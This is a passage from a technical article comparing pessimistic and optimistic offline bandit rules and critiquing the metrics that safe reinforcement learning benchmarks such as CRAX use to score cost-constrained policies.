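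Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that does well on one problem can have arbitrarily larger regret, measured as a ratio, on another. In their construction, both regrets shrink toward zero as the data grow, so the ratio becomes enormous even though the greedy rule has almost no regret. Competitive ratios have the same weakness when the optimal loss is close to zero. The theorem rules out a universally best offline rule, but it doesn't show that choosing the wrong one always leads to large absolute regret.

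### How often does pessimism win?

The pessimistic rule does well if the data include many trials of at least one good action. The optimistic rule needs many trials of every bad action, because otherwise it may pick a bad one that has few trials.

With many actions, the first condition is easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the K actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one trial each. The pessimistic rule then has the lower regret bound with probability at least

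$$1-\frac{m!\,(K-m)!}{K!}.$$

If half the actions have plentiful data, this is 50% for two actions, 83% for four and 99.6% for ten.

Since these figures compare bounds rather than actual regret, Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did better on half the problems. The researchers then generated up to 10,000 problems for each larger number of actions, with plentiful data on a random half or quarter of the actions. The share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both other rules quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

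This result depends on how the data were collected. Pessimism does better the more a dataset looks like the record of a competent decision-maker. In another simulation with 100 actions, pessimism did better than optimism when 30% of the data came from the best action or the tenth-best. Optimism did better when the data included very few trials of the good actions and many of the others.

### Weighting problems by what the data can show

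Xiao and colleagues' third result gives pessimism a theoretical advantage by changing the score. They divide the regret on each problem by a measure of its difficulty, then take the worst case:

$$\max_{\text{problems}}\ \frac{\text{regret}}{\text{error in estimating the best action's value}}.$$

The denominator is the smallest average error that an estimator could achieve if told which action was best. It is of order $1/\sqrt{n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the number of trials of the best action. The ratio therefore penalizes a learner more for missing a best action with plenty of data than for missing one with hardly any.

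In the clinic, the error is about 1/√400 = 0.05 if Old is best and 1/√4 = 0.5 if New is best. The pessimistic rule's worst weighted regret is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, while the other two rules have 0.3/0.05 = 6, so the pessimistic rule no longer ties with them.

Pessimism does well on this score because its regret depends only on how well the learner knows the best action. If the confidence intervals hold and LCB denotes the lower end of an interval, then

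$$\mu^*-\mu_{\text{chosen}}\ \le\ \mu^*-\text{LCB}_{\text{chosen}}\ \le\ \mu^*-\text{LCB}_{\text{best}}\ \le\ \frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{n^*}}.$$

The first step holds because the true mean of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, the second because the rule chose the action with the highest lower bound, and the third because the interval is $2\beta/\sqrt{n^*}$ wide. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's weighted regret is at most of order √(log n) for n data points. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. If New has a single trial and is slightly worse than Old, both rules still choose New with substantial probability, however much data the clinic has on Old.

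### Was the weighting chosen to favor pessimism?

One can object that this argument is circular, because the weights come from the same inequality that bounds the pessimistic rule's regret, so pessimism predictably scores well. A different weighting would favor optimism. The optimistic rule's regret depends on how well the learner knows the actions that are worse than the best one. Dividing by that uncertainty instead reverses the clinic's figures, giving the optimistic rule 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the pessimistic rule 0.3/0.05 = 6. Xiao and colleagues describe their result as only a characterization of pessimism.

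The reply that their weighting matches what the data can support is a reasonable account of blame, but it doesn't show that the loss from missing New matters less. If Old is best, the clinic has 400 results showing how good it is, and a rule that passes it over has ignored strong evidence. If New is best, the clinic has only four results to go on, so missing it is understandable. But a patient who would have done better on New loses the same 0.3 however many results the clinic has.

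Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, defend pessimism in a way that doesn't depend on the weights. Overestimating even one bad option can lead a learner to choose it, but underestimating options does little harm as long as one good option keeps a fair estimate. They argue that most real tasks have enormously many bad policies, few good ones and too little data on nearly all of them. Some bad policy will then look excellent by luck, and a greedy learner will probably choose it.

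This is a claim about which problems are common, and other researchers dispute part of the evidence for it. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) object that the promising results in offline learning almost always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data suit pessimistic algorithms, and the researchers call this way of collecting data unrealistic. They also show that when actions change the state of the world and a policy chosen in advance collects the data, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length. A learner can't make up for that much missing data by treating uncertainty differently. With two actions, 20 steps and more than 20 states, the bound includes a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

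If the evaluator states a prior, the dispute has a definite answer in each case. Suppose the clinic starts with even odds that New's mean is 0.3 or 0.9. Four results averaging 0.7 raise the probability that the mean is 0.9 to about 56%, so New's expected result is 0.636, slightly better than Old's 0.6. The pessimistic rule still chooses Old, which would be correct only if the prior probability that New's mean is 0.9 were below 44%. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that relying on lower bounds is inherently flawed when the score is expected regret under a prior, and proposes an algorithm that minimizes a bound on that regret directly.

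### Scoring against a reference policy

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises a more basic objection to the tie. Xiao and colleagues compare rules that are pessimistic or optimistic about reward, but score them by regret. The difference between reward and regret hardly matters when a learner can explore, because the learner eventually resolves its uncertainty. Offline, the policy with the best guaranteed reward can differ from the one with the lowest worst-case regret, as X and Y did for the hospital. The paper argues that neither goal is better, so a designer has to choose between them.

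It proposes choosing a reference policy and maximizing the worst-case improvement over it. For the clinic, switching from Old to New could lose 0.3, and so could switching from New to Old, so the best choice is to keep whichever policy is the reference. In tests on 14 robot-control datasets with near-expert reference policies, the resulting policy was no worse than the reference on any of them and clearly better on five.

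In offline learning, a natural reference is the logging policy, the one that produced the data. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compare against it because worst-case regret against the best action doesn't distinguish between the rules. If the clinic kept prescribing the treatments in their past proportions, its average result would be 0.597 or 0.603, depending on New's true mean.

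| Choice | Regret against past practice if New's mean is 0.3 | If New's mean is 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| New | 0.297 | −0.297 | 0.297 |

This score clearly favors the pessimist, but like regret against a default action, it assigns zero regret to a clinic that never changes its practice.

Sentenac and colleagues also show that the comparison changes when the learner can keep collecting data. The pessimistic rule may never try New again, so its worst-case regret against the best action grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 5,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 140 for the optimistic rule. Their algorithm, OTO, makes the optimistic choice when it has enough budget to cover a possible loss and the pessimistic choice otherwise, much as Conservative UCB falls back on its default. They prove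 that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two rules on both kinds of regret, for any number of rounds.

Recent surveys still recommend pessimism when no further data will arrive. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the lower-bound rule for offline bandits, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls pessimism the generic recipe for offline decisions. The second survey appeals to safety, saying that doctors should prefer treatments with evidence behind them and that a self-driving car should avoid maneuvers its training data hardly cover. Those are reasons to care about the worst outcome, which maximin, unlike worst-case regret, measures directly.

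## What do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks report in practice?

The clinic choosing between Old and New had only two options, so an evaluator could calculate the exact regret of every rule. That isn't possible for a neural network learning to make a simulated robot walk, because nobody knows the best safe way to walk. Researchers instead compare learning methods on a shared set of tasks, called a benchmark.

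Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, in 2019. Safety Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds running robots that must keep to a speed limit. The newest suite is CRAX, from June 2026. All three use constrained Markov decision processes. Researchers call the total reward of an episode its return.

Benchmarks usually report the final policy's average return and average cost per episode. The policy counts as safe if its average cost is within a fixed limit, d.

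### How CRAX scores a policy

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. In one, a small robot collects goals among hazards. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. Some costs count unsafe steps, and others grow with the size of the breach, such as how far a foot lands inside a hazard zone. The cost limit is 25 per episode on every task, although episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the limit allows one unsafe step in eight on the shortest task and one in 80 on the longest.

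The team trained seven safe methods, along with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, for 500 million steps per run. The simulations took two weeks on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated year on Safety Gymnasium. The team averaged the return and cost of each final policy over 128 episodes. A method wins a task at a given level if it has the highest return among those with an average cost below 25.

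| Method | How it handles the limit | Wins out of 24 | Share of the 24 within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | bounds the expected cost of each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-Lag | adjusts a price on cost | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |

No method came first on both scores, and each score has a weakness. On the hardest walking task, five methods stayed within the limit with a return of 0.1 or less, while PPO reached 15.6 by exceeding it. P3O's return of 0.1 still counts as one of its eight wins. The share within the limit does not reflect the size of a breach. PPO-Lag's only failure, an average cost of 25.3, counts the same as PPO's 1,153 on the humanoid running task.

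Small differences in cost near the limit can decide which method wins. On the hardest version of a robot-arm reaching task, CRPO, another safe method, earned a reward of 140.0 at an average cost that rounds to 25.0, but FOCOPS won with a reward of 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. This system gives no credit for staying well below the limit, and doing so usually lowers reward. When Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lag with SACLag, a method that reuses old experience, SACLag ended with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks. PPO-Lag used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more reward.

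### Violations during training and afterward

A final average leaves out what happened while the policy was learning. This omission matters a great deal for a learner that explores in the real world, the case most of the bandit theory addresses. It may not matter for a robot trained in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody.

In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues add two scores for the whole of training. Let R(t) and C(t) be the average return and cost per episode after t training steps, with T steps of training in all, and let R* be the highest final return of any safe method on that task:

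$$\text{reward efficiency}=\frac{1}{T R^{*}}\int_0^{T}R(t)\,dt,$$

$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{T d}\int_0^{T}\max\{0,\,C(t)-d\}\,dt .$$

Both measures closely resemble the theoretical scores. One minus the reward efficiency is the average regret, as a share of R*, against a comparator that earns R* throughout. The cumulative violation is the positive part of the excess over the limit, averaged over training and divided by the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the limit.

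On the easiest level of the eight tasks, P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency of the four methods tested, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lag with a more responsive penalty. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks. While learning to run as a humanoid, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average, yet its final policy had an average cost of 19.3, which was within the limit. Reward efficiency includes reward earned while over the limit, so a learner can improve its score by exceeding the limit, as Bold did in the running example. A learner that never moves can have zero cumulative violation, which is the best possible score.

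On two of the eight tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, not even PPO. The limit didn't restrict anything on those tasks, so having no violations there isn't evidence of caution.

### Safe on average, unsafe in many episodes

The limit in these benchmarks applies to expected cost, so cheap episodes can offset expensive ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report how often single episodes went over. They adjust the price on cost with a controller called ADRC, which estimates disturbances and corrects for them, and compare it with the PID controller that PPO-PID uses. With each controller they trained two learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, to make a simulated swimmer move. The limit was 25, and the final policies did as follows:

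| Method | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 30.10 | 22.44 | 28.0% |
| PPO with ADRC | 29.39 | 16.77 | 14.2% |
| TRPO with PID | 28.72 | 21.34 | 37.9% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 36.32 | 19.03 | 12.2% |

All four would count as safe in CRAX. A margin below the limit is useful because it absorbs some of the variation between episodes. TRPO with ADRC had the fewest bad episodes and the highest return, so the extra safety didn't always reduce reward.

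Zhang and colleagues measure violations during training with two formulas. If N episodes have costs C₁ to C_N, and N_v of them exceed the limit, then

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{N_v}{N},\qquad \text{violation magnitude}=\frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{i:\,C_i>d}(C_i-d).$$

The rate corresponds to the unsafe-round count, so it also ignores the size of a breach. The magnitude was meant to measure size, but because it is divided by N_v, it can fall when a learner does more harm. A learner with one excess of 90 has a magnitude of 90. If it adds nine more violations of 1 each, its magnitude falls to 9.9, although its total excess rises to 99.

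The published figures don't seem to follow this formula. With one older method on a box-pushing task, 65.5% of training episodes exceeded the limit, the magnitude was 12.5 and the average cost was 35.0. If 12.5 were the average excess in the violating episodes, the excess averaged over all episodes would be about 8.2, so the average cost could be at most 33.2. The figures fit if the researchers divided the total excess by all N episodes. This gives the positive-part total per episode, which adding small violations can't lower.

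Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks also treat a lower average cost as an improvement when the cost is already below the limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, PPO's average training cost was 4.63 with PID and 3.43 with ADRC. A learner that stood still in a safe place would have a lower average cost than either.

### How quickly a learner recovers

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, look at what happens after a learner goes over the limit. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction that takes effect only during a violation and adapts to how sharply cost responds to a change in the policy. They tested it on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks and proposed three measures, using the average cost in each training epoch, a block of 20,000 steps:

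- Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, after leaving out the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to the return within the limit.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it, J_after/J_before.

On one navigation task, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to recover and PPO-Lag took 7.1. Both preserved about 100% of their return. CSPO also had fewer violations, about 66 compared with 112, so it did better on this task whether judged by recovery time or by violations.

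On some tasks, time to safety and violation counts rank methods differently. On the humanoid task, APPO recovered fastest, in 4.2 epochs, but had 135 violations, while CUP took 6.3 epochs and had only 36. Time to safety favors short violations, however many there are. A learner that alternates between one unsafe epoch and one safe epoch has a nearly perfect time to safety while breaking the limit half the time. The measure also gives no credit to a learner that never breaks the limit, because there is no recovery to time.

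Reward preservation has the same zero-point problem as competitive ratios. If the return drops from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2, which looks as if the return doubled. A learner that earns almost no reward before and after a violation can also score 1. In a button-pressing task, PPO with a PID controller had a reward preservation of 0.83, even though its final return was −1.36.

Leaving out the first 30% of training makes sense for judging stability, but it excludes the period when a learner has the least data. If all 80 of Bold's unsafe plays came at the start of its 1,000 rounds, its measured violation frequency would be zero.

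### Counting safe successes

A score that requires success and safety in the same episode is harder to satisfy by doing nothing. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose the safe goal count:

$$\text{safe goal count}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{episode } i \text{ reaches the goal and } C_i\le d\}.$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The tests used a simulated maze, where each step inside a danger zone adds 1 to the cost and the cost limit is 5. SafeDQN combines a standard learning method with a penalty on cost. SafeDSR, the paper's new algorithm, learns rewards and costs separately from movement. Each method had 500,000 steps, and the figures are averages over ten seeds.

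| Maze | Method | Goals reached | Goals reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | PPO-Lag | 25,727 | 1,094 |
| One room | SafeDQN | 15,933 | 8,139 |
| One room | TRPO with PID | 6,868 | 6,035 |
| Two rooms | PPO-Lag | 8,856 | 5 |
| Two rooms | SafeDSR | 3,534 | 2,147 |
| Two rooms | TRPO with PID | 20 | 0.3 |

The count shows both extremes. In the one-room maze, PPO-Lag reached the most goals, but only 4% of them safely. In the two-room maze, TRPO with PID finished training with an average cost of zero, which on its own would suggest a perfectly safe policy, but its return was −10 because it wandered for 1,000 steps without finding the goal.

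The safe goal count doesn't subtract anything for unsafe episodes. SafeDQN has the highest count in the one-room maze, but it also reached about 7,800 goals unsafely, compared with about 830 for TRPO with PID. An operator who expects serious harm from each unsafe trip would prefer TRPO with PID despite its lower count. Reporting safe and unsafe episodes separately would avoid this problem. The number of steps is also fixed, so a method that learns quickly gets more attempts, and a longer detour around danger lowers the count even if it makes each trip safer.

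### Averaging over several limits

The choice of limit affects how much reward a cautious learner gives up. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit by 10 lowered returns by much more than loosening it by 10 raised them. Researchers who test a method at several limits sometimes combine the results into one normalized cost. If C(d_i) is the average cost of the policy trained for limit d_i, then

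$$\text{normalized cost}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{C(d_i)}{d_i},$$

where m is the number of limits and a value of 1 or less counts as safe.

Averaging the ratios lets low ones offset high ones. Suppose a method produces a cost of about 21 whatever the limit. For limits of 15, 25 and 35, the ratios are 1.40, 0.84 and 0.60. The average is 0.95, so the method passes although it exceeds the strictest limit by 40%. Replacing each ratio with max{0, C(d_i)/d_i − 1} before averaging would prevent this.

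The measures also differ in how they treat a learner that earns nothing and causes no cost, and in whether they reward unused budget:

| Measure | Score for earning nothing at no cost | Effect of lowering cost further below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost within the limit | passes | none |
| Cumulative violation | 0, the best score | none |
| Violation rate | 0, the best score | helps if it prevents bad episodes |
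| Average cost as a score | 0, the best score | always helps |
| Time to safety | undefined | none |
| Safe goal count | 0, the worst score | none, or harmful if it takes longer |
| Normalized cost | 0, the best score | always helps, and can offset other breaches |

### When the aim is to avoid every unsafe step

A benchmark with a cost budget of 25 can underrate a learner that aims for a stricter limit. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the learner's expected cost is 1 per episode. A second learner with a 2.5% chance has an expected cost of 25. Both are within the budget, so the benchmark ranks them by return, and the second wins if its extra unsafe steps raise its return at all. The first learner's lower return then looks like needless caution, although it was solving a harder problem.

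The mismatch can also make a method's settings hard to choose. PPO-Sauté, one of the methods in CRAX, shows the learner how much of its budget remains, to keep each episode safe and not just the average. On the goal-collecting task, changing one setting for discounting the budget took the method from a return of 34.6 and a cost of 93.6 to a return of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2. The first policy behaves as if there were no budget, and the second hardly uses it. An evaluator who wants to test a stricter aim should lower the limit for every method, so that all the methods solve the same problem.

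A policy can also keep its cost low by ending the episode early. In CRAX, an episode ends when a walking robot falls, which leaves less time for cost to build up. One task adds a cost for falling, but the task of running under a speed limit doesn't. A humanoid that falls over immediately can therefore stay within the cost limit on that task without learning to control its speed.

### How much a clean record proves

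An average cost below the limit gives little information about rare disasters. Suppose a humanoid incurs no cost in 127 test episodes and breaks the speed limit in all 2,000 steps of the 128th. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, its average cost per episode is 2,000/128, or about 15.6, which is below the limit.

Even a record with no violations leaves room for doubt. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still consistent with such a record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

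$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once n is at least a few dozen.

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Running 300 episodes without a violation can't establish that the violation rate is much below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a violation, under conditions similar to deployment.

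The first row of the table applies to training runs. Ten seeds produce ten different policies, and running more episodes with those policies provides no information about the policy an eleventh seed would produce. Even if all ten were perfectly safe, up to 26% of future training runs could produce an unsafe policy.

Returns also vary between seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level and measured the margin of error on final scores, averaged over return and cost. This margin was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs had similar scores, but later runs had different ones. Small differences between methods tested on three to five seeds may therefore be due to chance.

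### What stands in for the safe optimum

The theoretical scores usually compare a learner with the safe optimum, which researchers can compute with a linear program when the problem is small and its rewards, costs and transitions are known. None of the four benchmark studies from 2026 reports this optimum. The most common substitute is the best return that any tested method achieved within the safety limit, but some researchers also use the return of an unconstrained learner or the learner's own earlier return.

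Unconstrained PPO's return is a poor upper bound on what a safe learner can earn. Removing a limit can't lower the best achievable return, but PPO doesn't always reach that best. On the middle level of CRAX's goal-collecting task, PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. FOCOPS's regret against PPO would be negative, but for a different reason than Bold's, since FOCOPS stayed within the limit and PPO had not found a good policy.

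The best tested method has the same problem and may also be unsafe. The reward efficiency formula excludes unconstrained PPO when setting R*, but includes other methods even if they exceed the cost limit. On the easiest level of a task in which a robot circles a point, P3O had the highest final return of the four methods in the efficiency comparison, with an average cost of 29.0. Adding a method with a higher return would also lower the other methods' efficiency, even though their behavior hadn't changed.

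Results from the easiest box-pushing task show how misleading such a comparator can be. In the main comparison, PPO-Lag earned 26.6 and FOCOPS earned 64.3, both within the safety limit. Tomilin and colleagues then changed a general PPO setting that controls how far the policy can move in one update. With three seeds, a shorter run and the same safety limit, PPO-Lag earned 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. Most of its original loss had therefore come from poor tuning of the underlying learner, so the gap of nearly 38 between the two methods doesn't measure how much PPO-Lag lost by being too cautious. The safe optimum is probably at least 81.2, which means FOCOPS also had a shortfall that the original comparison couldn't show.
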